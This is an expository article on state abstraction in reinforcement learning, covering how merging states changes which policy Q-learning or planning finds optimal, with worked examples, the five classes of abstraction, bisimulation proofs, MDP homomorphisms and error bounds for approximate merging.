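# How the choice of state representation changes which policy counts as optimal

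## States, policies and what merging states does

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. The program chooses its actions based on a description of its situation, called the state. In most practical problems, the full description is too detailed to learn from. A hospital patient's record may hold dozens of measurements, and a program that treated every combination as a separate state would rarely see the same one twice. Designers therefore group similar states, drop variables, or train a network to compress the input. Each of these methods produces a state abstraction, which is a rule that maps many detailed states to one coarser state.

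Merging states prevents the program from acting differently in situations it can no longer tell apart. Less obviously, it also changes the problem that the learning method solves. The best policy in the changed problem can be a poor one in the real problem, even when a perfect policy is still available.

### The decision process

The usual mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) defines an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $T(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of arriving in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R$, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$. The discount factor lies between 0 and 1, and a reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, so later rewards count less. In tasks that are certain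 to end, $\gamma$ can be 1, and the learner adds up the rewards without discounting them.

The Markov assumption is that, given the current state and action, earlier history adds nothing to the prediction of the next state and reward. A state that contains only a thrown ball's position violates this assumption, because where the ball goes next also depends on its velocity. Adding velocity to the state satisfies it.

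A policy $\pi$ is a rule that says which action to take in each state, possibly with some randomness. Its value in a state, $V^\pi(s)$, is the total discounted reward that the learner can expect when it starts there and follows the policy. The Q-value is the same quantity with the first action left open:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s')$$

Every finite MDP has at least one policy that achieves the highest possible value in all states at once. The Q-values of that policy are written $Q^*$, and choosing the action with the largest $Q^*$ in each state is optimal.

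Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates $Q^*$ from experience without a model of the transitions. The learner keeps a table of guesses. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r$ and landing in $s'$, it moves one entry of the table a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards a new target:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

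The target combines the reward the learner received with the table's current estimate of the rewards that follow $s'$. If the learner keeps trying every action in every state and $\alpha$ shrinks at a suitable rate, the table converges to $Q^*$. This guarantee depends on the Markov property, because the target uses $s'$ as a complete summary of what matters for the future.

### Merging states

A state abstraction is a function $\phi$ that sends each ground state, a state in the original description, to an abstract state. A learner that sees only $\phi(s)$ has to behave alike in all the ground states that share an abstract state. Russo (2020), in *Approximation Benefits of Policy Gradient Methods with Aggregated States*, writes the set of policies that remain open to it as

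$$\Pi_\phi = \{\pi : \pi(s) = \pi(s') \text{ whenever } \phi(s) = \phi(s')\}$$

Each policy in $\Pi_\phi$ is still an ordinary policy for the original problem. *Performance-Driven Environment Abstraction with Multi-Timescale Learning* (2026) describes the translation explicitly. In a ground state, the agent looks up the state's group and follows what the policy specifies for that group. Each policy therefore has a definite value in the original problem, whatever a simplified model predicts for it.

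Building the simplified model takes one more ingredient. The ground states inside an abstract state may pay different rewards and lead to different places, and the model needs a single number for each. Abel's construction gives every ground state a weight $w(s)$, with the weights inside each abstract state $x$ adding up to 1, and takes averages:

$$R_\phi(x,a) = \sum_{s \in x} w(s)\,R(s,a), \qquad T_\phi(x' \mid x,a) = \sum_{s \in x} w(s) \sum_{s' \in x'} T(s' \mid s,a)$$

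Merging states produces an abstract MDP that has the Markov property by construction, but the abstract states that the learner meets in practice may well lack it. Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026) give a small example in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*. From a first state, action $a$ leads to state 2a and action $b$ to state 2b. Taking $a$ in 2a leads to state 3 with reward 0, while taking $a$ in 2b leads to state 4 with reward 1. If 2a and 2b are merged, the effect of $a$ in the merged state depends on which action came before it. No choice of weights removes this dependence, and each choice produces a different abstract MDP that is only an approximation.

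In Q-learning, the weights usually depend on how the learner gathered its experience, not on a choice by the designer. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Reinforcement Learning with Soft State Aggregation*, proved that Q-learning on clusters of states converges to the solution of a weighted abstract MDP. The weights are the shares of time that the data-gathering policy spends in each ground state of a cluster. Changing that policy also changes the final Q-values, which does not happen when every state has its own row in the table. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024), a survey of the wider case where the learner's internal state is not Markov, reports convergence under similarly mild conditions, chiefly that the learner keeps trying every action in every internal state, so convergence is not evidence that the states were adequate.

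### Three meanings of "optimal"

Once a designer has merged states, "the optimal policy" can mean three different policies. The ground optimum is the best policy when every ground state can be told apart. The best expressible policy is the member of $\Pi_\phi$ with the highest expected reward in the real problem. The abstract-model optimum is the best policy in the weighted model, and it is the policy that Q-learning on merged states finds. The value loss of a learned policy is how much less expected reward it gets in the real problem than the ground optimum. Most of the theory of state abstraction concerns the gaps between these three policies.

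The gap between the ground optimum and the best expressible policy can be arbitrarily large. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan show this in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* with an example that has two states and two actions. In the first state, action A gives a reward of $R$ and moves to the second state, while B gives $-R$ and stays put. In the second state, A and B swap roles. A learner that can tell the states apart receives $R$ at every step. If the states are merged, a learner that always takes the same action receives $R$ at most once and $-R$ at every other step. With $R = 1$ and a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, the ground optimum is worth 10, and always taking the same action is worth at most $-8$. Choosing between A and B with a fair coin at each step is worth 0 on average. The best expressible policy may therefore have to be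 random, which is never necessary in an ordinary MDP. Here it is worth $10R$ less than the ground optimum, so the gap grows in proportion to $R$.

Alternating A and B would do far better than the coin, at worst $-1 + 9 = 8$. But the learner must remember its last action to alternate, so the alternating policy is not in $\Pi_\phi$. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (2024) makes the same criticism of standard Q-learning, whose final policy applies one rule at every time step and can lose reward as a result.

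"Best" also needs a starting point once states are merged. Two ground states in one group may call for opposite actions, so that any gain in one is a loss in the other, and then no expressible policy is best everywhere, as Singh and colleagues also show. Abel's definition settles the matter by averaging over the distribution of starting states:

$$\pi^*_\phi = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi_\phi} \; \mathbb{E}_{s_0}\!\left[V^{\pi}(s_0)\right]$$

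The gap between the best expressible policy and the abstract-model optimum arises when the learning method picks the wrong member of $\Pi_\phi$, even though the representation keeps the information a good policy would need. Abel notes that a good policy must be expressible before any method can learn it, but that this does not guarantee that any method will learn it. *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses the term "optimal policy equivalence" for the case in which the best policy of the abstract model is still optimal in the ground problem, and treats it as a goal that the choice of groups must achieve.

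People settle for the abstract-model optimum, even though they want the best expressible policy, because the latter is hard to compute. Dynamic programming, the step-by-step method that makes ordinary MDPs tractable, relies on the Markov property and in general cannot find the best policy on states that lack it. An exact method exists when the model is known, but *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (2025) calls it intractable for all but small toy problems. Practitioners instead run Q-learning as if the merged states were Markov and hope the answer is close.

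### A four-state example

The best expressible policy can differ from the abstract model's optimum even in a problem small enough to solve by hand. *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables* (Jong and Stone, 2005) describes a task with two state variables, X and Y, each 0 or 1, and two actions, drawn as a solid and a dashed arrow. An episode that starts at X=0 lasts two steps, and there is no discounting.

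At X=0, the value of Y makes no difference. The solid action gives a reward of 0 and leads to (X=1, Y=1). The dashed action gives a reward of 1 and leads to (X=1, Y=0). The episode ends after two actions. At (X=1, Y=1), both actions give a reward of 3. At (X=1, Y=0), solid gives 0 and dashed gives 1.

With all four states visible, solid at X=0 is worth $0 + 3 = 3$ and dashed is worth $1 + 1 = 2$, so the optimal ground policy takes solid first. Jong and Stone ran Q-learning on the four separate states for 50 episodes. In the two X=0 states, they report learned values of 2.81 and 2.93 for solid, against 1.92 and 1.48 for dashed. These values were not yet exact, but they already ranked the actions correctly.

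The policy "solid when X=0, dashed when X=1" is optimal in all four states, and a learner can follow it without ever seeing Y. Jong and Stone call a variable like Y "policy irrelevant", and it seems natural to delete it.

Suppose the designer does, leaving two abstract states, X=0 and X=1. Let $w$ be the weight of (X=1, Y=1) inside the merged state X=1, so that (X=1, Y=0) has weight $1-w$. In the abstract model, solid at X=1 pays $3w$ on average, and dashed pays $3w + (1-w) = 1 + 2w$. Dashed is at least as good for every $w$, so X=1 is worth $1 + 2w$. Going back one step,

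$$Q(\text{X=0, solid}) = 0 + (1+2w), \qquad Q(\text{X=0, dashed}) = 1 + (1+2w)$$

The dashed action's value is exactly 1 higher than the other's, whatever the weights, because both actions lead to the same abstract state and differ only in immediate reward. Discounting does not change this difference, since it reduces the value of both futures equally. Collecting more data, or collecting it differently, will not change the result either.

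There are only four deterministic policies on the merged states, so it is easy to compare what each one earns starting from X=0 with what the abstract model predicts.

| Action at X=0 | Action at X=1 | Reward earned | Reward predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| solid | dashed | 3 | $1 + 2w$ |
| solid | solid | 3 | $3w$ |
| dashed | dashed | 2 | $2 + 2w$ |
| dashed | solid | 1 | $1 + 3w$ |

The optimal policy in the abstract model is dashed followed by dashed, which earns 2, a value loss of 1. (At $w = 1$ the last two rows tie, and breaking the tie the wrong way would earn only 1.) The best expressible policy earns 3, the same as the ground optimum, so the whole loss comes from which expressible policy the learning method chose. Jong and Stone credit Andrew McCallum with observing in 1995 that the distinctions needed to represent an optimal policy may not be enough to learn it.

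Merging only the two X=0 states would have been harmless, because they have the same rewards and lead to the same states. Merging the two X=1 states causes the problem, because one ground state has a value of 3 and the other has a value of 1. The best action is the same in both, but the decision one step earlier depends on the difference between their values.

### Why nobody notices

Suppose a team deploys the learned policy and refits the abstract model to the resulting data. The policy always takes dashed at X=0, so every visit to X=1 is to (X=1, Y=0), and $w$ is 0. The refitted model correctly predicts that the policy earns a total reward of 2, but it puts the value of solid at X=0 at 1, when the true value is 3. No episode in the data contradicts this estimate, because the policy never takes solid at X=0.

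A little exploration changes the prediction only slightly. If the learner tries solid at X=0 in one episode out of twenty, $w$ rises to 0.05 and the predicted value of the learned policy rises to 2.10, a discrepancy that most people would attribute to noise. Data from a policy that picks its actions at random would be more revealing at first, because they make $w$ equal to one half, so the model predicts 3 while the deployed policy earns 2. Refitting on the deployed policy's own data then removes the discrepancy without correcting the mistake.

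The total reward of the episodes that begin with solid would correct the error, but Q-learning discards it, because its target replaces all reward after the first step with the table's entry for X=1. In *An Analysis of Direct Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markovian Domains*, Pendrith and McGarity studied learners that credit each action with the full undiscounted reward that followed it. For a general class of non-Markov problems, the best policies on the available observations are then stable resting points of learning. That guarantee fails with discounting or with one-step targets like those of Q-learning. In the four-state task, a learner that follows the best expressible policy and credits each action with the whole episode's reward sees 3 after solid and 2 after dashed, so it keeps its policy.

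Searching over policies directly also works here. If the learner takes solid at X=0 with probability $p$ and dashed at X=1 with probability $q$, it earns $3p + (1-p)(1+q)$ on average. This rises with $p$ at a rate of $2 - q$, which is at least 1, so a method that improves actual reward in small steps will push $p$ up to 1 from any starting point. More generally, Russo proves that on the same merged states, the worst-case loss per step of such policy gradient methods can be far smaller than that of methods that fit a value function first. The proof covers only where the search converges. It also assumes that the designer can start episodes across a wide range of states, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible with patients or customers.

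Learning from full returns can still fail if the learner pools them across merged states before comparing actions. Young and Sutton (2020), in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, construct a task in which the first move leads left, through states B and D, or right, through C and E. The right path earns 2 in total and the left path 0. The value function assigns one shared value to B and E and another to C and D. Their algorithm fits these two values to true returns, weighted by how often the current policy visits each state, and then looks one step ahead to choose the better move. If the current policy goes right with probability $\rho$, the fitted value is $3\rho$ for B and E and $3\rho - 1$ for C and D. Left looks better by 1 for every $\rho$, so the algorithm settles on the worse path after one round. Rearranging the rewards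 along the same two paths can make the algorithm switch back and forth forever, or make the outcome depend on the starting policy.

Once the algorithm has settled on the left path, its fitted values for B and D are 0 and $-1$, both correct, and the error over all the states that the policy visits is zero. The fitted value for C is also $-1$, but its true value is 2. The policy never visits C.

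## Choosing which distinctions to keep

In the four-state task, the designer merged two states that called for the same action but had different values, and the learner no longer found the optimal policy. A stricter rule for merging would have prevented this but left a larger table to learn. Researchers had proposed many such rules by 2006, when Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman sorted them into five classes. The classes differ in how much two ground states must have in common before they can share an abstract state. Walsh, Li and Littman's *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* restates the main theorems about the classes and uses them to transfer an abstraction from solved tasks to new ones.

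### Five conditions for merging

The table lists the classes from finest to coarsest. $V^*(s)$ is the value of $s$ under an optimal policy, which equals the largest $Q^*(s,a)$ over actions $a$.

| Class | What $s_1$ and $s_2$ must share |
|---|---|
| Bisimulation | The same reward, and the same chance of reaching each abstract state, for every action |
| All-policy Q-values | $Q^\pi(s_1,a) = Q^\pi(s_2,a)$ for every action and every policy $\pi$ in $\Pi_\phi$ |
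| Optimal Q-values | $Q^*(s_1,a) = Q^*(s_2,a)$ for every action |
| Best action and value | The same best action, and $V^*(s_1) = V^*(s_2)$ |
| Best action only | The same best action |

Written out, bisimulation requires that for every action $a$ and every abstract state $x'$,

$$R(s_1,a) = R(s_2,a), \qquad \sum_{s' \in x'} T(s' \mid s_1,a) = \sum_{s' \in x'} T(s' \mid s_2,a)$$

In Abel's example, an agent has to reach the exit at the far end of a wide, empty hallway. The agent's state is its row and column. A step forward from any cell leads to the next row, and a step sideways stays in the same row, so all the cells in a row satisfy the condition. For a hallway $N$ cells wide and $M$ cells long, merging the cells in each row reduces the number of states from $N \times M$ to $M$.

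Merging only one row of cells breaks the condition, because a step forward from that row leads to one of several separate cells, depending on the column, which the agent can no longer see. A policy that walks on in one column and turns back in the next would even give the merged cells different values. Under an optimal policy, however, they are all equally far from the exit, so this merge still belongs to the optimal Q-values class.

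Two states can also have equal Q-values under every policy without being bisimilar. Suppose every action in one state gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. In another state, every action gives a reward of 0 and leads to a third state, where every action gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Without discounting, every action in the first two states has a Q-value of 1 under every policy, but the states are not bisimilar because their immediate rewards differ.

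An example for the best action and value class is a pair of states with the same best action, which gives a reward of 3 and ends the episode in both. The only other action also ends the episode, but its reward is 0 in the first state and 2 in the second, so choosing it by mistake loses 3 in the first state and only 1 in the second.

The class of abstractions that preserve only the best action includes those that drop what Jong and Stone call "policy irrelevant" variables. They looked for such variables in Taxi, a standard test problem with 500 states, in which a taxi picks up a passenger at one of four points on a grid and drives to another. Until the taxi has picked up the passenger, the best move does not depend on the destination, although the total reward does because some trips are longer.

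### Why each class contains the one before

Li, Walsh and Littman proved that if a finer class of abstraction allows two states to be merged, so do the coarser classes. For example, two bisimilar states have equal Q-values under any policy that acts the same way in states that are merged together. Taking the same action in either state gives the same reward and the same chance of reaching each abstract state. The policy then chooses the same action whichever ground state it has reached within that abstract state, so the second rewards are also equal on average, and the same reasoning applies to every later step.

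Abel states the condition for all policies, but here it is restricted to policies in $\Pi_\phi$. This is necessary because a policy that can tell merged states apart may act well after one of two bisimilar states and badly after the other, which gives them different Q-values.

If merged states have equal Q-values under every policy in $\Pi_\phi$, they also have equal optimal Q-values. Policy iteration can start from any policy in $\Pi_\phi$ and repeatedly switch, in each abstract state, to the action with the largest Q-value. Merged states have the same Q-values, so each new policy still acts the same way in all of them and stays in $\Pi_\phi$. The process ends at a policy that is optimal in the ground problem, and because that policy is in $\Pi_\phi$, its Q-values are equal across merged states.

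States with identical optimal Q-values have the same best action and the same largest value. Dropping the requirement that the largest values match gives the last class, in which states need only share a best action.

Coarser classes allow smaller tables, but a designer needs to know more to use them. The designer can check bisimulation from the rewards and transitions alone, but the three coarsest conditions refer to $Q^*$ or to the best action, which the designer would normally learn only by solving the original problem.

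### Bisimulation keeps the optimum

*Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026) calls bisimulation one of the strictest forms of abstraction that preserve the optimal value. The idea comes from the study of Markov chains, which have no actions. As *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) recounts, Kemeny and Snell described in 1960 when grouping the states of a Markov chain produces another Markov chain, and bisimulation extends this to processes with actions and rewards. Under bisimulation, the abstract states a learner encounters in practice have the Markov property, which coarser classes of abstraction do not guarantee.

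The condition is equivalent to requiring that taking one step in the ground problem and then merging states gives the same result as merging first and then taking one step in the abstract model. *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this equivalence using category theory. Terminology varies. *On the relation of bisimulation, model irrelevance, and corresponding regret bounds* reserves "model irrelevance" for the same-model condition and uses "bisimulation" for a looser relation that permits coarser merging.

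We can prove by induction on the number of steps left that bisimulation keeps the optimum. Let $V_m(s)$ be the most reward a learner can expect in $m$ steps from ground state $s$, and let $\bar V_m(x)$ be the same quantity for abstract state $x$ in the abstract model. The induction shows that $V_m(s) = \bar V_m(\phi(s))$ for every $s$ and $m$.

With no steps left, both sides are 0. Suppose the claim holds for $m-1$ steps, and let $x = \phi(s)$. For any action $a$,

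$$R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{m-1}(s') = R_\phi(x,a) + \gamma \sum_{x'} T_\phi(x' \mid x,a)\, \bar V_{m-1}(x')$$

The rewards match because all the ground states in $x$ have the same reward for $a$, so their weighted average is that reward. The sums match too. All the ground states in a given $x'$ have the same $V_{m-1}$ by assumption, so only the total chance of landing in $x'$ matters, and that chance is the same for every ground state in $x$. Taking the maximum over actions on both sides gives the claim for $m$ steps.

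With bounded rewards and $\gamma$ below 1, $V_m$ approaches $V^*$ as $m$ grows. Every action therefore has the same optimal Q-value in $s$ as in $\phi(s)$, so an action that is best in the abstract model is also best in the ground problem. The weights do not affect this result because they only average equal values.

These equalities must hold for every action, including those the current policy never takes. Xin Li (2026), in *Poincaré Meets Bellman*, describes two situations that have the same outcome under the action "wait" but different outcomes under "use". An agent that only waits gathers no evidence about whether it may merge them. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accepts this limitation in exchange for more compression, and weights differences in reward and transitions by how often a given policy visits each state and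 action. In one example, an infinite chain of states can collapse into one under a policy that always moves right, but not under one that always moves left. Such an abstraction may need rebuilding whenever learning changes the policy.

### What planning needs

Planning means solving the abstract model by dynamic programming. Walsh and colleagues report that the resulting policy is optimal in the ground problem for every class except the coarsest, best action only. A single calculation shows why the other coarse classes work and where this one fails.

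Suppose merged states have the same optimal value, so that it makes sense to write $V^*(x')$ for an abstract state. Looking one step ahead in the abstract model, and using these true values for the next state, gives

$$R_\phi(x,a) + \gamma \sum_{x'} T_\phi(x' \mid x,a)\, V^*(x') = \sum_{s \in x} w(s)\, Q^*(s,a)$$

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the true optimal Q-values inside $x$. If these values are all equal, as in the optimal Q-values class, the average equals the true value whatever the weights, so the abstract model has exactly the right solution.

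In the best action and value class, the average for the best action is still exactly $V^*(x)$. For any other action, it is an average of numbers that are no larger than $V^*(x)$. The best action therefore still comes out on top, and the value of $x$ is still correct. Only the values of inferior actions depend on the weights. (Every ground state needs some weight. Otherwise the average could ignore a state in which an apparently equal action is worse.)

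When merged states share a best action but differ in optimal value, $V^*(x')$ is not well defined and the calculation cannot begin. The abstract model uses an average instead, which hides the difference between the high-value and low-value states in $x'$, as in the four-state task.

Abel's summary table of abstraction types can mislead because it lists a value loss of zero for the best-action-only class. Abel defines value loss by the best expressible policy, so the zero does not apply to the policy that planning in the abstract model produces. Abel states separately that this class does not always preserve the optimum.

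### What Q-learning needs

Walsh and colleagues report that Q-learning on the abstract states converges to an optimal policy when states are grouped by bisimulation, all-policy Q-values or optimal Q-values. Once the Q-table holds the true values, the average target for an action is the same in every ground state of a group, so it does not matter which of those states the learner visits.

In the best action and value class, Q-learning may never settle unless the behaviour policy, which gathers the data, stays fixed. In the earlier two-state example, the best action earns a reward of 3 in both states, while the other action earns 0 in the first state and 2 in the second. If a share $w$ of the other action's trials happen in the first state, its table entry tends towards $2(1-w)$. As the behaviour policy changes, $w$ changes, and the entry can drift between 0 and 2 throughout learning. The entry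 stays well below 3, so the greedy policy, which takes the action with the largest entry, is still optimal. Q-values that never settle therefore don't prove that the representation is unsound.

When states are merged only because they share a best action, Q-learning can converge to a table whose greedy policy is suboptimal, as in the four-state task. Walsh and colleagues note that searching over policies directly may still work. Jong and Stone propose merging states only temporarily. They place each merge inside an option, a sub-policy that runs for several steps and that the learner can choose like any other action. The option ignores the irrelevant variables while it runs. The main learner still has access to the full state, so it can compare the option with the ordinary actions and stop using it where it does harm. Each option also ends with probability 0.01 at every step, which lets the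 learner escape a bad one.

Jong and Stone also warn against deleting multiple variables based on tests of each one separately. If a state contains two copies of an important variable, the learner can do without either copy if it has the other. Each copy therefore passes the test for irrelevance, but deleting both removes the information.

### Three abstractions of one grid world

Walsh and colleagues compare three of the classes on a small grid world. Its state consists of the coordinates X and Y, a Color and a Counter. Color and Counter each take $d$ values. Two of the four actions, CounterUp and ColorUp, are available everywhere. CounterUp raises the Counter by one, with a penalty of 1. ColorUp raises the Color by one, with a penalty of 1 plus the current Color. Both variables return to 0 after their highest value.

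| Class | Variables kept | Growth with $d$ | Planning finds the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abstraction | X, Y, Color, Counter | $d^2$ | yes |
| Optimal Q-values | X, Y, Color | $d$ | yes |
| Best action and value | X, Y | none | yes |
| Best action only | X | none | no |

No reward depends on the Counter, so all three abstractions drop it. The Color affects one Q-value, that of ColorUp, through the penalty for taking that action, so the optimal Q-values class has to keep the Color. But an optimal policy never changes the Color, so the best action and its value are the same for every Color, and the next class drops it too. With $d = 10$, each position on the grid has 100 states in the original problem, 10 in the first abstraction and one in the second.

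The best-action-only class also drops Y, because X alone is enough to pick the best action. But the value of a position still depends on Y, so dynamic programming on X alone gives a suboptimal policy in the full problem. Of the five classes, the best-action-and-value class is the coarsest that guarantees optimal planning.

Finding these variables required first solving a grid world of the same kind optimally. Walsh and colleagues acknowledge that this takes a long time, but argue that the time is justified because the results can be reused. They solve a sample of small tasks, work out which variables each solution needs, and then ignore the other variables in new and larger tasks.

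### Matching actions as well as states

All five classes compare actions by name, which hides some similarities between states. In a square grid with the goal in the north-east corner, a cell and its mirror image across the diagonal through the goal are the same distance from the goal, and moving east from one corresponds to moving north from the other. Bisimulation cannot merge the two cells because "east" has different effects in them.

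Balaraman Ravindran and Andrew Barto dealt with this through MDP homomorphisms. As defined by Ravindran (2004), in *An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, a homomorphism consists of the usual map $\phi$ from ground states to abstract states and, for each ground state $s$, a translation $g_s$ from its actions to abstract actions. With $R'$ and $T'$ as the rewards and transitions of the abstract problem, it requires

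$$R'(\phi(s), g_s(a)) = R(s,a), \qquad T'(x' \mid \phi(s), g_s(a)) = \sum_{s' \in x'} T(s' \mid s,a)$$

If every translation leaves the actions unchanged, this reduces to bisimulation. The same induction as before shows that $Q^*(s,a)$ equals the optimal Q-value of $g_s(a)$ in $\phi(s)$. To act in the ground problem, the agent looks up the best abstract action and takes any action that translates to it.

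Ravindran illustrates this with four states and two actions. From $s_1$, both actions lead to either $s_2$ or $s_3$, with different probabilities and no reward. In $s_2$, action $a_1$ gives a reward of 0.8 and leads to the final state $s_4$ with probability 0.8, and otherwise back to $s_1$. Action $a_2$ gives a reward of 0.2 and leads to $s_4$ with probability 0.2. In $s_3$, the effects of the two actions are swapped. If we compare actions by name, we cannot merge any two of the four states.

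A homomorphism can merge $s_2$ and $s_3$ by mapping $a_1$ in $s_2$ and $a_2$ in $s_3$ to the same abstract action. Both actions in $s_1$ then always lead to the merged state, so they become a single action too. This reduces the problem from eight state-action pairs to four. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the better abstract action in the merged state is worth about 0.95 and the other about 0.82. The better one corresponds to taking $a_1$ in $s_2$ and $a_2$ in $s_3$ in the ground problem.

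That policy acts differently in two merged states, so it is not in $\Pi_\phi$. The agent can follow it only if some part of the system still reads the ground state and translates the action. Deleting the variable that distinguishes $s_2$ from $s_3$ would make this impossible.

### Looser conditions from recent work

Exact homomorphisms are rare, and recent papers look for weaker conditions that still keep the optimum. *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes* treats an abstract state as a probability distribution over ground states. Its condition is that every transition distribution in the ground problem is a linear combination of these distributions.

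Suppose every action in every state leads to a next state drawn from distribution $k_1$, from distribution $k_2$, or from an even mixture of the two. The paper argues that a homomorphism needs at least three abstract states here, because it distinguishes all three kinds of transition. The new condition needs only two. The expected future value after the mixture is the average of the values after $k_1$ and $k_2$, so the mixture doesn't need its own abstract state.

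This method optimises a policy that still chooses actions by ground state. It reduces the computation needed to evaluate a policy, because the largest matrix it inverts has one row per abstract state instead of one per ground state. It does not help an agent that cannot observe the ground state, or a designer who wants a smaller table of actions.

*Realizable Abstractions* (2025) loosens the condition in another direction, for agents that carry out one abstract action as several ground steps. In one of its examples, two ground states share an abstract state that the abstract model leaves with probability $\gamma/(1+\gamma)$ at each step. A reward of 1 that follows the exit is then worth

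$$\frac{\gamma \cdot \frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}}{1 - \gamma \cdot \frac{1}{1+\gamma}} = \gamma^2$$

This is the same as if the agent always left after exactly two steps. The abstract model gives the correct discounted value, although it gets the timing of a single episode wrong. No homomorphism with this grouping exists, and the paper proves that bisimulation is strictly more demanding than the paper's own condition.

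A designer who cannot establish any such condition can still bound the error. For tasks where the aim is to reach or avoid certain states, Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues (2026) show in *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* that a model built by averaging merged states can put the chance of success too high or too low. In one of their examples, an action leads to a particular state with probability 0.1 from one of two merged states and 0 from the other, so the averaged model uses 0.05 for both.

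They compare two alternatives to averaging. One keeps the whole range, here 0 to 0.1, and computes the best and worst cases. The other treats the problem as a game in which an opponent chooses which of the merged ground states the agent is in. Both give an interval guaranteed to contain the true optimal value, and a wide interval is a sign that the merge has hidden something important. In their experiments, the game version performed best overall. Their method of choosing the groups currently requires solving the full problem first, so it is mainly useful when groups found on a small problem carry over to a larger one.

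### A guarantee for one reward function

All five conditions depend on the reward function, either directly or through the Q-values, so a proof that a merge is safe holds only for that reward function.

Suppose a delivery robot can drive to a north dock for a reward of −2 or to a south dock for a reward of −1. Unloading at either dock gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. The two docks have the same reward and the same future, so merging them is a bisimulation. Driving south is optimal, with a total reward of 9, compared with 8 for driving north, and the model with merged docks gives both totals correctly.

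The customer at the north dock raises its payment to 13. The transitions stay the same, but driving north is now worth 11, while driving south is still worth 9. In the abstract model, the merged dock has a single value $v$ between 10 and 13, depending on the weights. Driving north is worth $v - 2$ and driving south $v - 1$, so the robot keeps driving south and gives up 2 on every delivery. The robot never visits the north dock, so its records don't show the loss, as in the four-state task.

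Changing one reward moved this merge from the finest class to the coarsest. Unloading is still the best action at both docks, and the policy "drive north, then unload" is still expressible. If the best actions at the two docks had differed under the new rewards, the merge would have fallen outside all five classes.

A bisimulation remains valid under some changes of reward. Its condition on the transitions does not depend on rewards, so the merge stays safe as long as each action has the same new reward in all states within a merged group. Checking this does not require solving the problem again.

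The coarser classes can fail even under a change that applies equally to all states. In the earlier example, one state gave a reward of 1 immediately and another gave it after a delay, so both were worth 1 under every policy. If each step now subtracts 0.1 from the reward, the first state is worth 0.9 and the second 0.8, and the merge is no longer in the all-policy Q-values class. A discount factor below 1 has a similar effect. For the same reason, the grid world's Color variable is safe to drop only while no reward depends on reaching a particular Color.

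In practice, a safety requirement can determine which states to merge. Schmidt and colleagues, for example, study an electric taxi that must not run out of battery. Whether the passenger is on board doesn't affect this requirement, so their abstraction omits that distinction. The same abstraction would be useless for learning to deliver the passenger.

A designer who expects the reward to change can choose the variables based on several tasks. The transfer method of Walsh and colleagues, for example, keeps a variable if any of the solved tasks needs it. Their guarantee assumes a large sample of tasks, and they warn that the kept variables may not be enough to find the optimal policy if the sample is small or the new task is unusual.

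## Deciding how much error to tolerate

Exact conditions for merging states rarely hold outside problems built to satisfy them. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, generated a random decision process with 100 states and found no two with identical optimal Q-values, so merging on equal Q-values left all 100 states in place. When transition probabilities are estimated from finite samples, even two states that behave identically will show slightly different frequencies, and an exact test will keep them apart. Designers therefore merge states that are nearly alike, and have to decide how large a difference to tolerate.

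### From a small difference to a bound on the loss

Abel and colleagues replace equality with a tolerance $\varepsilon$. In the version based on optimal Q-values, two ground states may share an abstract state only if $|Q^*(s_1,a) - Q^*(s_2,a)| \le \varepsilon$ for every action. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can be worth more than $1/(1-\gamma)$. For the abstract-model optimum, whatever the weights, they prove that

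$$\text{value loss} \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Let $\Delta$ be the largest gap between an optimal Q-value in the abstract model and the corresponding one in the ground problem. An abstract Q-value is a weighted average, over the ground states in a group, of the immediate reward plus the discounted abstract value of the next state. Replacing the abstract future values with the true ones changes this average by at most $\gamma\Delta$. The result is an average of true Q-values from one group, which all lie within $\varepsilon$ of each other. So $\Delta \le \varepsilon + \gamma\Delta$, which gives $\Delta \le \varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

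Next, the abstract model can overestimate the value of the action it recommends by up to $\Delta$ and underestimate that of the best action by up to $\Delta$. The recommended action's value is therefore within $2\Delta = 2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of the best. Finally, the agent may make a mistake of this size at every step, and adding up the discounted mistakes multiplies the bound by $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$.

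With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the loss is at most 2 out of a possible 10. With the same $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is 200, which guarantees nothing because the loss can't exceed 100. The bound is informative only when $\varepsilon$ is below $(1-\gamma)/2$. To guarantee a loss of no more than a tenth of the maximum, $\varepsilon$ must be at most 0.005 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and at most 0.0005 at $\gamma = 0.99$, where Q-values can be as large as 100.

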